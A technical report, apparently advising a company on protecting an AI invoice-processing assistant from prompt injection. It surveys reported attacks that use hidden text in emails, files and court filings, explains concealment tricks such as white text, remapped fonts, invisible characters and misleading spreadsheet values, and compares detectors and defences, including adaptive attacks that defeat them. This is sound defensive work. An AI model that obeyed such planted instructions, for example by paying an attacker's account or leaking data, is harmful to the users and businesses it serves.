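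Files can also carry prompt injections. The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) reports that crafted content in a project workspace could make Amazon's coding agent leak data once the user opened the workspace and sent the agent a message. InkJect, an attack DeepKeep reported a month earlier, used an image in a code repository. Coding agents normally read project files to understand the task, and both attacks exploited this. The invoice assistant likewise has to read attachments to do its job.

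The number of such reports reflects researchers' efforts more than criminal activity, because a researcher can show that a product is vulnerable without any criminal having attacked it. In August 2025, for example, the researcher Johann Rehberger alone published a report a day on prompt injection flaws. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) lists ChatGPT, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot among the products covered by the middle of the month.

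### Hidden prompts in manuscripts and court filings

Some people hide prompts in documents to influence a decision about themselves. Unit 42 mentions job applicants who put "hire me" prompts in their CVs, and cites a July 2025 Guardian report that scientists had hidden text in academic papers to get positive reviews from AI. Unit 42 describes such cases as low-impact or anecdotal, but they are still relevant to invoices, because an invoice is also supplied by the person who wants a favourable decision based on it.

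In July 2026, Matthew Elliott, who was suing a medical company in a Connecticut court without a lawyer, filed a motion containing instructions in white 3-point type. According to the judge, quoted in Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026), the text directed any AI model reviewing the document to agree with it and to work towards reversing a decision by the court's chief clerk.

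The hidden text had no effect because the court does not use AI to process documents. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) reports that the judge noticed unusual white space while reviewing the filings on paper. Elliott claimed to be auditing the court's AI systems and hid further messages in later filings. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) quotes the judge's view that a filing depends on the premise that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote", and the same is true of an invoice.

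The judge revoked Elliott's right to file electronically but still allowed paper filings, according to Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight*. This punishment would also work as a security measure, since white text does not show when printed on white paper. In an earlier Brazilian case, the court's own AI flagged a hidden prompt and the lawyers were fined $16,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*. Both cases became public because the hidden text was detected. A filing that successfully influenced an AI summary would be less likely to attract attention.

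### Does hidden text dominate?

The best-described cases suggest that attackers mostly use text that people cannot see.

| Case | Who planted the instruction | Carrier | Concealment | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barracuda's phishing cases | Criminals | Email | HTML comments, invisible styling, encoding, zero-width characters | No victim reported |
| Fake library and DeBank sites | Criminals | Web page | Off-screen or hidden text, metadata | No loss shown |
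| Tools for sale | Criminals | Email, PDF, calendar invite, web page | White text, file code, image descriptions | Not seen at scale |
| Scam advertisement | Criminals | Web page | Hidden text | No confirmed success |
| EchoLeak | Researchers | Email | Ordinary business wording | Worked; no customers affected |
| ShadowLeak | Researchers | Email | Visually hidden text | Worked in tests |
| Connecticut filing | Litigant | Court document | White 3-point text | No AI read it |
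| Brazilian filing | Lawyers | Court document | Hidden text | Court's AI flagged it |

None of these cases involved an adversarial perturbation or a typographic injection, although an instruction written in the page image was the most effective attack on commercial models in Chen and colleagues' tests. The "image descriptions" in the criminal tools are text fields attached to a picture, which a model can read without processing the picture itself.

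An attacker can make hidden text in seconds, without a model's weights or hundreds of trial queries. But some attacks work without it. EchoLeak did, and *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) reports another that relied on a fabricated conversation. A company that only removed invisible text would remain exposed to both.

Large scans of the web also found mostly hidden text, but their methods could hardly have detected instructions in images. Google searched the HTML and plain text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and left social media for a separate study. SecurityWeek explains that Google looked for known injection patterns, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false positives. The results included pranks, attempts to deter AI agents, search engine manipulation, helpful guidance and some malicious instructions. The search would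 have missed any instruction drawn inside a picture, so its results don't show how common such pictures are.

Even the text results need careful interpretation, because many of the apparent injections Google found were examples in research papers, educational posts and security articles. Unit 42's article, for example, includes a directive for AI agents not to follow its examples or apply OCR to its screenshots. A simple scanner could flag that harmless directive as an attack.

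Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the malicious category in Google's scans grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint saw the same injection templates on several domains, which suggested organised tooling. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's finding that attackers were not yet making significant use of the data-theft prompts researchers had published in 2025. Criminals may therefore take many months to adopt a published attack, and the strongest image attacks date from 2026.

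### What the absence of reports can show

The absence of reported image attacks is informative only if somebody would probably have noticed and reported them. If each attack independently has probability *d* of leading to a public report, the probability of no reports after *n* attacks is (1 − *d*)ⁿ. When *d* is 1%, this probability is 37% after 100 attacks and 5% after 300, so the lack of reports would be good evidence against several hundred attacks but poor evidence against a few dozen. If *d* is close to zero, the lack of reports is almost no evidence about how many attacks have occurred.

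For image attacks, *d* may well be very low. An application that logs only extracted text keeps no record of an instruction in the picture. A payment to the wrong account may look like ordinary invoice fraud, and an investigator may never check the image the model received. The invoice company can improve its chances of discovering an attack by keeping the original file, the image as the model received it and a record of every tool call.

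The team should deal first with hidden text in emails and PDFs, because criminals already use it in emails and sell tools for hiding text in both. The team also needs protection against instructions that look like normal business requests, since EchoLeak showed that these can pass a filter. Readable text in page images should remain a high priority even though no crimes have been reported, because the victim may never recognise the attack. The observed cases give no reason to raise the low priority of adversarial perturbations.

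## Finding and removing hidden text in documents

A company could leave hidden text in a file and rely on the model to ignore it. Two small experiments from the autumn of 2026 show when this works and when it doesn't. In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) built a fake council web page about bin collections with six instructions for AI assistants, such as emailing files to an outside address. Five were hidden and one was a visible note. Text extraction dropped an HTML comment and an image's alternative text (a description for people who cannot see it). The other four survived, including white text and text in a block that browsers do not display. Saxton then asked a home-built system about the bins by three routes, one of which used an agent that could run commands and send email. Each time, the system answered correctly, listed the four instructions as untrusted and followed none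 of them.

Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex an algebra quiz with five visible questions and asked for a complete answer sheet. One version had a sixth question only in the PDF's text layer, along with hidden requests aimed at AI systems. Both assistants ignored those requests but solved the sixth question, and Claude noted that it was not on the printed page.

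Howard ran each model once per version, which is far too few runs to estimate a failure rate. However, the sixth question looked like more of the work the user had asked for, not like an attack, and an extra charge or a second bank account on an invoice would look the same. The accounts-payable team should therefore remove hidden text from invoices before the model reads them.

### Comparing the text with the page

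Attackers can hide text in so many ways that a list of known tricks will always be incomplete. Comparing the extracted text with the visible page does not depend on the trick. The Eclectic Light Company's *Hiding text in PDFs* (2026) recommends this method after demonstrating white text, one-point text and text behind an image, all made with an ordinary PDF editor. For the invoice assistant, it would work as follows:

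1. Identify the file's true type from its contents, not from its name or the type that the email declares. Hold any file that the software cannot open, including password-protected ones.
2. Extract everything that could reach the model: the text layer, hidden layers, comments, form fields, alternative text, bookmarks, attachments and metadata.
3. Render each page as an image, as an ordinary viewer would show it.
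4. Run OCR on the image.
5. Compare the two texts in both directions, and record where each unmatched word sits on the page.

| Technique | Why the two texts differ |
|---|---|
| White or transparent text | The extractor reads the characters and ignores their colour |
| Tiny text | The letters shrink to a speck on the page, but their character codes stay the same |
| Off-page text | The viewer cuts the page at its edge, but the extractor may not |
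| Covered text | A picture hides the words, which remain in the file underneath |
| Remapped font | The font draws one letter, while a separate table tells the extractor that it is another |
| Replacement text | An accessibility field gives the extractor different words for a visible passage |
| Invisible Unicode characters | They take up no space on the page, but the extractor passes them on |
| Comments and alternative text | The normal page view omits them, but some extractors include them |

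Most of these techniques add words to the extracted text. A remapped font or replacement text instead swaps one word for another, so the extracted text and the visible page each contain words the other lacks.

Ordinary extraction software offers little protection. OneOffTech's *Ultraviolet* (2026) ran a PDF containing text hidden in seven ways through 13 parser configurations. Only one, LLMWhisperer, omitted the white text from its output, and it also omitted the text hidden in the other six ways. OneOffTech suggests that the cloud parsers that omitted hidden text had converted the page to an image and run OCR on it.

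The extractor in step 2 has to find at least as much text as the one that feeds the model, which is hard to guarantee when the model's provider does the extraction. Even two versions of the same tool can extract different text. In *Beyond the Editing Canvas*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two releases of the converter pandoc on Word files with an off-page text box. Version 3.8.3 missed the box in every sample, and version 3.10 read it in every sample. The company can avoid this uncertainty by sending the model the checked text instead of the original file.

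### Invisible Unicode characters

The software should count invisible characters in the extracted text before deleting them. OCR cannot return these characters, so if the software deletes them first, the extracted text will match the OCR text and nobody will learn that the sender hid something.

*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark for injections in web content, strips control characters and applies NFKC, a standard procedure that replaces variant forms of a character with the usual one. NFKC turns a full-width "A" into an ordinary "A" but does not change a Cyrillic "а", which looks identical to the Latin letter. *ResumeShield* (2026), which describes a defence for CV-screening systems, deletes Unicode format characters and separately converts look-alike letters to Latin. This still misses variation selectors, invisible characters that normally change the style of an emoji, because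 Unicode does not classify them as format characters.

Removing zero-width characters can damage legitimate text in Persian and several Indian scripts, which need them, and converting look-alike letters would garble the name of a Greek or Ukrainian supplier. The team could clean a copy for the comparison and leave suppliers' names unchanged in the text that goes to the model. Any invisible or non-Latin character in an account number is reason enough to hold the invoice.

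### One invoice with an invisible line

Suppose a one-page invoice has 166 visible words and a 14-word instruction in white text for the assistant to pay a different account. The extractor returns all 180 words. OCR misses the white text and misreads 3% of the visible words, or about five, perhaps taking a zero for the letter O or "rn" for "m". The comparison therefore finds 19 words in the text layer that OCR did not return, or 10.6% of the total.

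A threshold on that percentage would work badly. A legitimate 180-word invoice might have 25 words of payment terms in print too small for OCR, plus five ordinary errors. Its mismatch would be 16.7%, higher than the malicious invoice's.

The number of consecutive unmatched words is more informative. If OCR misreads each word independently with probability *e*, a text of *n* words will contain on average (*n* − *k* + 1)*e*ᵏ runs of *k* misread words. With *n* = 180 and *e* = 0.03, a threshold of three words would cause about 19 false alarms in the company's 4,000 monthly invoices. A threshold of four would cause fewer than one and would still catch the 14-word line.

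Real OCR errors cluster where the print is small or unusual, so they are not independent. *PhantomLint*, the hidden-prompt detector, raised three false alarms in a test on 3,257 conference papers. Two came from words with non-English letters and one from a passage in a very small font. The software should therefore run OCR again on each flagged area at a higher resolution. OCR will then pick up the honest supplier's payment terms but still miss the line of white text.

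The problem with sharper OCR is that it may read text no person would notice. The OCR engine in *PhantomLint* could read letters one shade away from the white background, so the tool blurs low-contrast areas before running OCR. The invoice team would also need to set a minimum letter size and treat anything smaller as hidden, even if OCR can read it.

Some mismatches come from errors in the file itself. DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* found systematic errors in a PDF's text layer, which the researchers had at first taken as the correct version. Transparent text can also be legitimate, because scanners add a layer of it to make scans searchable. A rule against all transparent text would flag every invoice scanned this way, whereas a comparison of the text layer with the page image would find the same words in both, and the invoice would pass.

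The four-word rule misses smaller changes. An attacker could scatter the hidden words among visible ones, although a limit on total mismatches would probably catch 14 extra ones when the team expects five. Changing only the account number would create a single mismatch, so the payee, amount and account must match exactly. International bank account numbers (IBANs) help because their check digits mean an OCR error will almost always produce an invalid number. If the page and the text layer give two different valid IBANs, the company should stop the payment and call the supplier on a number it already has.

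### How well the detectors work

| Detector | Method | Attacks handled | Harmless files flagged | Time per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PhantomLint* | Searches for suspicious phrases, then compares them with OCR | 113 of 113 real documents | 3 of 3,257 (0.09%) | 68 seconds |
| Thienpreecha and Subramanian | Classifier using PDF structure and extracted text | 971 of 973 synthetic PDFs | 78 of 1,946 (4.0%) | Not given |
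| Liu and Ming | Rules for suspicious PDF structures | 25 of 25 samples the rules were written for | Up to 6.81% for a single family of rules | Under 0.3 seconds |

*PhantomLint* has the best results, but they depend on a list of ten phrases, such as a request for a positive review. The tool runs OCR only on passages that resemble one of them. Most of the 113 documents came from web searches for similar phrases, so the perfect score is weak evidence that it would catch prompts worded differently. The list also helps keep the false positive rate low, because the tool flags a passage only if it resembles a listed phrase and fails the OCR comparison. An instruction to pay a different account might resemble none of the phrases, so the invoice team should run the OCR comparison on all the text and expect a false positive rate above 0.09%.

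Thienpreecha and Subramanian provide the clearest evidence against checking extracted text alone. PromptGuard, a widely used text classifier for prompt injection, caught only 25% of the injected files in their test. Their own detector caught nearly all of them, but with a 4% false positive rate, it would wrongly hold about 160 of the company's invoices each month. The test files were synthetic one-page PDFs, and no attacker adapted to the detector. The detector also did worse than chance on acrostics, which spell out an instruction in the initial letters of ordinary text. It rated the file with the acrostic as more suspicious than its harmless counterpart in only 42% of pairs.

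A simpler word-based classifier scored perfectly in the same study, but the researchers rightly discounted the result because the classifier had learned to recognise marker words that their own software inserted with each injection. A buyer who sees a perfect score on a vendor's synthetic documents should ask whether the vendor checked for this problem.

Liu and Ming recommend using their scanner to sort files, not to block them. Its main advantage is speed, since rendering and OCR took over 20 seconds per academic paper on the same hardware. Even at that rate, processing 4,000 invoices a month would take only about 22 hours of computing, so the accounts-payable team can run OCR on everything. A company with millions of documents might use the scanner to choose which ones to compare.

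Liu and Ming also tested the safety filter built into OpenDataLoader, a PDF extractor for AI systems. By default, the filter removed near-zero-size text and hidden layers but missed white text, covered text, off-page text and remapped fonts. Because it misses white text, the default filter fails against the concealment used in the Connecticut court case and tested by criminals.

*PhantomLint* and the Liu and Ming scanner are publicly available, and Thienpreecha and Subramanian have published their code and data. But all three come from research projects, so a company that adopts one should plan to maintain it itself.

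### Word and Excel files

Suppliers sometimes send invoices as Office files, in which hidden material is normal. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, found hidden text in 7% of 1,000 real Word documents and speaker notes in 71% of presentations. Blocking every file with hidden text would therefore stop about one in 14 harmless Word files.

Unlike PDFs, Excel files can hold several versions of a number in one cell. Number formats can make Excel display 1,000,000 as $1,000, while most extractors return the full million. A cell can also store a formula and an old result. In an example from Liu and colleagues, Excel recalculates the formula and shows 57,299, while an extractor that cannot calculate formulas returns 92,874, the result the attacker stored. An injection detector would miss both tricks because neither involves an instruction.

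A better model does not solve this. Li gave misleading extracted text to GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, and all three repeated the attacker's version in every trial. None flagged a total that was a thousand times too high.

Li's defence, Prism, rebuilds the visible text by applying the Office format's own display rules. It drops hidden text, formats numbers and restores footers that extractors tend to miss. It recovered the correct text from all 28 new attack files. When Li used it to check another extractor's output, it flagged 5 of 193 harmless files (2.6%). The rule-based part takes about half a millisecond per document. When the rules do not determine the layout, Prism renders the file with two programs and compares the results, which takes about 12 seconds. Text set at half a point got past the rules, and Li has not yet tested whether rendering to an image would catch it.

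Using the rules for numbers and rendering for layout is sensible, because one of the two rendering programs misread the number format in Li's budget example. A team that only converts spreadsheets to PDF with LibreOffice may not get the page its staff see in Excel.

The number of legitimate spreadsheets an alarm would stop is harder to estimate. Li found that 7% of spreadsheets from government and open-data sources had number formats that changed the displayed value, and 6% had hidden sheets. Liu and colleagues found each feature in under 2% of a different collection, so the team has to measure the rate on its own suppliers' files.

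### Deciding what the model receives

| Choice | What it removes | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the visible text | Hidden text, comments and metadata | Alternative text, links, formulas and layout |
| Rebuild the file from safe parts | Scripts, macros and unknown objects, but not necessarily white text | Digital signatures, and often forms, formulas and attachments |
| Flatten the file to images | The text layer and everything else that the page does not show | Searchable text, accessibility tags, links, formulas, signatures and attachments |
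| Quarantine the file | Nothing, but the model never reads it | Staff time, and possibly a payment deadline |

Thomson Reuters' legal assistant, CoCounsel, already keeps only the visible text. According to the company's *When a filing says one thing to the judge*, CoCounsel runs OCR on every Word and PDF document that a user imports, so hidden text never reaches the model. The company gives no measurements, and some hidden text could still get through if its OCR can read text too faint for people to see, as the engine in *PhantomLint* could. OCR also adds a risk for invoices, because one misread digit could send a payment to the wrong account.

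The team can avoid most such errors by keeping only the words in the text layer that OCR confirms. In *Invisible Ink*, a presentation for the PDF Association, Wermelinger (2025) lists a similar method, which removes any content that doesn't change how the page looks. He rates it as slow and costly, but faster and cheaper than replacing all the text with OCR output. The software should log each deletion so that staff can review it.

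Content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) software takes a file apart and writes a new one containing only the kinds of content it recognises as safe. Wermelinger recommends "recreation instead of removal" for redacting confidential documents, because a PDF can hold copies of the same information in comments, bookmarks, thumbnails and entries that the PDF standard does not define.

However, security companies developed CDR mainly to stop malware, and plain text is harmless by that standard. A product that strips out macros and scripts may still copy a line of white text into the new file. Before relying on CDR, the company should ask the vendor whether the product checks that text is visible and that fonts display the same letters that the file stores. It can then test the product with a few of its own files.

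Flattening removes the text layer completely, whether or not it affects how readily the model obeys injected instructions. But it also deletes useful information, such as the XML attachment that carries the payment data in a ZUGFeRD electronic invoice. It removes bookmarks and accessibility tags too. OneOffTech reports that using these to find relevant passages made one client's workflow about 50% faster, with roughly 70% fewer tokens. Attackers can falsify attachments and tags as well, so the company should compare the XML with the visible page before using it.

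Any change to a signed file breaks its digital signature, so the company should keep the original and check the signature on it. A valid signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but the signer could have hidden text in it before signing.

For the invoice assistant, the best choice is to pass on the confirmed visible text and quarantine any invoice with a mismatched payment field or a run of four missing words. The clerk who reviews a quarantined invoice needs to see the page and the extracted text side by side, because hidden text can't be seen on the page alone.

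### Instructions that are on the page

The comparison cannot catch an instruction that a person could see. If an invoice contains a printed line saying the supplier's bank details have changed, the text layer and the OCR output will match. The email in the EchoLeak attack would have passed this check for the same reason.

The comparison also can't reliably detect instructions inside embedded pictures. OCR may find words in a picture that are missing from the text layer, but logos and stamps on legitimate invoices produce the same result. If the text is too faint or skewed for OCR, as in the InkJect attack on coding agents, the comparison will find nothing, although a vision-language model may still read it. The company could delete the pictures from digital invoices, but a scan or phone photo is itself a picture and may have no text layer to compare.

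## Changing the form of untrusted content before the model reads it

Some defences change how all outside content reaches the model, so that the model is more likely to treat it as material to read than as orders. These defences don't have to detect an instruction or recognise new wordings, so they can help against instructions printed in plain view, which comparing a document's text with its visible page does not catch. An attacker can still search for a wording that works despite the change.

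### Marking text as untrusted

The best-known of these defences is spotlighting, developed at Microsoft. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez et al., 2024) describes three versions. In each, the system instructions tell the model how to recognise the outside text and not to obey anything in it.

| Version | What the software does to the text | Main weakness |
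|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | Puts a marker before and after it | An attacker who learns the marker can fake the end of the document |
| Datamarking | Puts a special character between the words | Text without spaces escapes the simplest form |
| Encoding | Converts it to another notation, such as Base64 | Weaker models misread it |

A company can make the first two methods harder to fake by choosing a new marker for each document. A marker of *k* characters drawn from a set of *N* has *N*ᵏ possible values, so an attacker has one chance in 24.3 million of guessing five characters drawn from 30. Encoding needs a different precaution, because an attacker could submit scrambled text that a simple letter-substitution cipher would turn into a readable instruction. Hines and colleagues recommend Base64 because an attacker cannot control its output in this way.

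*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* tested three ways of marking untrusted text, using 1,000 documents that told the model to abandon its task and answer with a single keyword. Without a defence, GPT-3.5 Turbo followed that instruction at least half the time. Delimiting, which puts markers around the document, roughly halved the rate. In summarisation, datamarking, which inserts a marker between words, reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding the text, for example in Base64, reduced it to zero. Encoding also made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at ordinary language tasks, although GPT-4 mostly still performed well.

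An attack counted as successful only if it took over the whole answer. By that standard, an assistant that paid the attacker and then summarised the invoice correctly would have counted as resisting the attack. Hines and colleagues saw the same trends with a looser measure, but none of the attacks in their documents was designed to let the assistant complete the user's task as well.

Later tests in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) were less favourable. The researchers tried to make Gemini 2.0 copy a user's passport number into a calendar event that the attacker could read. Their three automated attacks succeeded in 97% to 100% of cases when the model had no defence. They tested each defence first with attacks optimised against the undefended model, then with attacks optimised against the defence itself.

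| Defence | Actor-critic attack: not adapted → adapted | Beam search: not adapted → adapted | Tree search: not adapted → adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | 18.0% → 82.4% | 13.0% → 64.8% | 75.2% → 82.2% |
| Paraphrasing by another model | 53.0% → 31.2% | 17.6% → 4.8% | 77.4% → 95.2% |
| Warning placed after the content | 5.8% → 8.4% | 0.2% → 0.0% | 1.2% → 10.8% |

Where adapting an attack made it less effective, the attacker could use the earlier version, so the higher figure in each cell is the relevant one. The warning did best, and its position seems to have mattered. When the researchers instead put a description of prompt injection, with examples, before the content, adapted attacks succeeded in 60% to 98% of cases. But the successful warning told the model not to reveal private information at all, a rule the invoice assistant could not follow strictly because it has to discuss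 each supplier's account details with that supplier.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found an even larger change on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which simulated agents do banking, travel, office and messaging tasks while reading tool results that contain injections. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded against spotlighting as little as 1% of the time. An automated search adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time, and human testers found 265 successful attacks. Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted content, failed in the same way.

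Spotlighting's effect also varies between models. In *AgentShield* (2026), AgentDojo's version of spotlighting gave no benefit or made things worse on three of four models. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that spotlighting cut attack success on Claude Haiku from 14.4% to 6.7%, but on Llama the rate was 23.3% with spotlighting and 22.2% without any defense. Paraphrasing worked better in the same paper, with attack success rates of 3.3% to 10.0% on the three models tested. However, paraphrasing is a poor choice for invoices because the paraphrasing model could change an account number and could itself follow the injected instructions.

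### Microsoft's version

In *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, Microsoft (2025) says it uses spotlighting in its own systems. The company calls the method probabilistic, meaning spotlighting makes an attack less likely to succeed but does not guarantee that it will fail. Microsoft therefore combines it with a filter, access limits, blocks on known ways of leaking data, and user approval for some actions.

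Customers can turn on spotlighting in Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for running AI models. As of June 2026, Microsoft's documentation listed it as a preview feature that was off by default and available only through the Chat Completions API. The service converts documents to Base64, which turns every three bytes into four characters. Microsoft doesn't charge separately for spotlighting, but the customer pays for the extra tokens, and a long document may exceed the model's input limit.

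The documentation also warns that the model occasionally mentions the encoding in its answer. Such a mention would look odd in an email to a supplier and would show an attacker which defence to work around.

Microsoft is less clear about whether the feature also detects attacks. Its preview announcement says spotlighting can find and block suspicious instructions, and shows a sample response that lists them with risk levels. The documentation describes only the encoding and leaves detection to the surrounding Prompt Shields filter. A customer can check by sending a test document and looking at the response. In the announcement, Microsoft also advertises a fall in attack success from over 50% to below 2%, but this is the 2024 result for the keyword attack on GPT models from 2023.

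For the invoice assistant, Microsoft's version is a low-overhead extra layer of defense for email bodies and extracted text. Encoding the text does not protect against an instruction that the model reads from a page image.

### Sending text as a picture

Pictionary, a defence published in September 2026, turns text into images. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Render Before Reading* that models learn to follow instructions mainly from written examples, while the pictures they are trained on are mostly there to be described. A model should therefore be less inclined to obey an instruction in a picture than the same instruction in text.

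The first test used 21 pairs of contradictory instructions, such as answering in French or in German. When six models received a single instruction, they nearly always followed it, whether as text or as an image. When one instruction came as text and the other as an image, the models followed the text more often. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the text about twice as often as the image, and Kimi-K2.6 about 300 times as often.

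Pictionary draws untrusted text as plain black letters on a white background and sends the model the picture instead of the text. The system instructions, the user's request and the tool descriptions remain text. Since the software can't identify which tool results an attacker has influenced, it draws all of them. The invoice assistant would receive email bodies, extracted invoice text and supplier records as pictures.

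The researchers tested ten models on two benchmarks. Their own benchmark, DirectInject, combines four documents with 14 unwanted tool calls, and an attack succeeds if the model calls the target tool, even with the wrong details. On AgentDojo, an attack succeeds only if the agent completes the attacker's exact goal. With seven fixed attack templates, drawing the text never increased the attack success rate. On DirectInject, the rate fell from 75.0% to zero on GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 98.2% to 55.4% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

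They then used three kinds of adaptive attack:

- A small model learned to write short additions to an existing attack.
- A language-model agent proposed, tested and revised whole attack templates.
- Seven experienced human testers spent 144 hours attacking the banking tasks, at a cost of about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 attack strategies, of which 386 worked on at least one model.

The researchers pooled all the successful attacks and replayed them on six models. They counted a combination of user task and attacker goal as compromised if any attack in the pool worked.

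| Model | Untrusted content as text | Untrusted content as image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |

The change on GPT-5.5 is tiny. The human testers' attacks alone produced the same two percentages on 42 combinations, with eight compromised as text and seven as images. On Opus 4.7, the count fell from six to five. These results give little reason to think Pictionary improves the most resistant models.

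The large improvement on Claude Haiku 4.5 was measured after the researchers changed the model's instructions. With its default instructions, the model had resisted every attack in the reported trials, often by putting off vague financial requests. The researchers therefore told it that it had enough information to act and should not ask for clarification. The figures don't describe the model's normal behaviour, but they are relevant to an assistant that pays bills without asking.

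### Comparison with defences that clean or block text

Zhang and colleagues compared Pictionary with three defences that use a model to inspect the text. DataFilter rewrites a document to remove injections, and PromptLocate finds the injected passage and deletes it. DataSentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the document. If the detector fails to repeat the key, it has presumably followed injected instructions instead, and the software blocks the document.

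The table shows the share of DirectInject combinations in which at least one of three attack templates worked. The last column shows the share of legitimate tasks the models completed.

| Defence | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.4 | Kimi-K2.6 | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1% | 87.5% | 71.4% | 96–99% |
| PromptLocate | 82.1% | 85.7% | 71.4% | 94–99% |
| DataSentinel | 64.3% | 69.6% | 58.9% | Not reported |
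| DataFilter | 32.1% | 12.5% | 17.9% | 87–88% |
| Pictionary | 3.6% | 3.6% | 3.6% | 99–100% |

Pictionary clearly did best, but the researchers did not adapt the three templates to each defence. When they optimised attacks against Pictionary on the same benchmark, the pooled success rate on GPT-5.4 mini was 17.8%. The other defences would probably also do worse against adapted attacks. Nasr and colleagues got past DataSentinel in every case they tried, using text that redefined the user's task instead of openly replacing it. The detector could still repeat its key, so it did not flag the text.

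### What drawing the text costs

A model can misread text shown as a picture, and some tasks require exact reading. On SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix real software bugs, reading text as pictures lowered GPT-5.4 mini's success rate from 66% to 56% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 66% to 57%, while Kimi-K2.6 stayed at 65%. An agent editing code often has to quote the existing line exactly, so one wrong character makes the edit fail. The share of Haiku's edits that failed because the quoted line did not exist rose from 0.8% to 37.4%, though it could try again. On a customer-service benchmark, which needs less exact copying, success rates fell by only 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points.

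Invoices resemble code in this respect. Claude Haiku 4.5 copied 99.4% of all words correctly from AgentDojo pages, but only 92.7% of the items containing a digit, an @ sign or the start of a web address. At that rate, if errors were independent, about 20% of invoices with three such items would contain at least one mistake. GPT-5.5 got 97.3% of these items right, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors on them. Many of the errors were in long runs of digits, such as a missing or extra zero in a bank account number. A company using Pictionary should have ordinary code copy the account number from the checked text, so that the payment doesn't depend on the model's reading.

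Misreading may also make Pictionary look slightly safer than it is. If an agent tries to pay the attacker but gets the account number wrong, AgentDojo counts the attack as a failure. In the test with fixed templates, counting such attempts as successes raised attack success rates for images by up to 6.2 percentage points.

Rendering every tool result as an image increased the cost of using the models by roughly 26% to 55%. Long documents also have to be split into pages. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 99% of the tasks when long tool results were split into separate pages, but only 14% when they were rendered as one tall image, often failing because Anthropic's API rejected the image.

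Zhang and colleagues have published their code, but a company would have to maintain the renderer itself. This makes most sense for a company that uses a cheaper, less resistant model and has measured a clear benefit on it. With GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7, the company would take on extra cost for almost no measured gain, and GPT-5.5 would also make some reading errors.

### Why the protection could disappear

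The difference between text and images depends at least partly on training. Zhang and colleagues compared versions of Qwen3.5-9B before and after instruction training and found that the success rate of text injections rose from 2.4% to 69.0%, while that of image injections rose from zero to 4.8%. Instruction training does not explain the whole difference, because a larger model, InternVL3.5-38B, already followed 50.0% of text injections and 2.4% of image injections before this training.

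The researchers then trained three open-weight models on 12,379 examples in which the instruction appeared as an image. The success rate of image injections rose by 13 to 19 percentage points on all three, although the examples contained no attacks. The researchers did not train a comparison group on the same instructions as text, so some of the increase may have come from extra instruction training of any kind.

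Developers have good reasons to train models to act on images, especially models that operate a screen. A routine model update could therefore weaken Pictionary even if the company's own software doesn't change. The accounts-payable team would have to repeat its tests after every update.

### Content that is already an image

Pictionary does not protect against an instruction in a scan, photo or screenshot, because the instruction is already in a picture. Chen and colleagues tested seven simple defences against the images they had optimised to trigger an unwanted tool call.

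| Defence | What it does | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sends the image unchanged | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Image-as-data warning | Tells the model that instructions in images do not come from the user | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Tool-use warning | Allows only tool calls that the user's message requires | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| JPEG compression | Saves the image at much lower quality | 21% | 24% | 65% |
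| Resizing | Halves the resolution, then restores the original size | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Filtered OCR | Adds OCR text from which another model has removed injections | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| Filtered OCR with warning | Also tells the model to ignore instructions found only in the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| OCR text wrapped in warnings | Adds the full OCR text between two notices that it is untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

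For this table, Chen and colleagues optimised each image against the undefended model and then tested it unchanged against each defence. The 5% for Gemini therefore applies to an attacker who doesn't know about the warnings and never revises the image. Spotlighting looked fairly strong against two of the three attacks on Gemini 2.0 that were not adapted to it, but adapted versions succeeded in 65% and 82% of cases. An attacker facing JPEG compression or resizing could start by making the letters larger.

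Even under these favourable conditions, the defences' effectiveness depended heavily on the model. The tool-use warning included the opening words of the attack as an example of what to ignore, yet it barely protected GPT-5.5. Resizing worked best on GPT-5.5 and much less well on the other two models.

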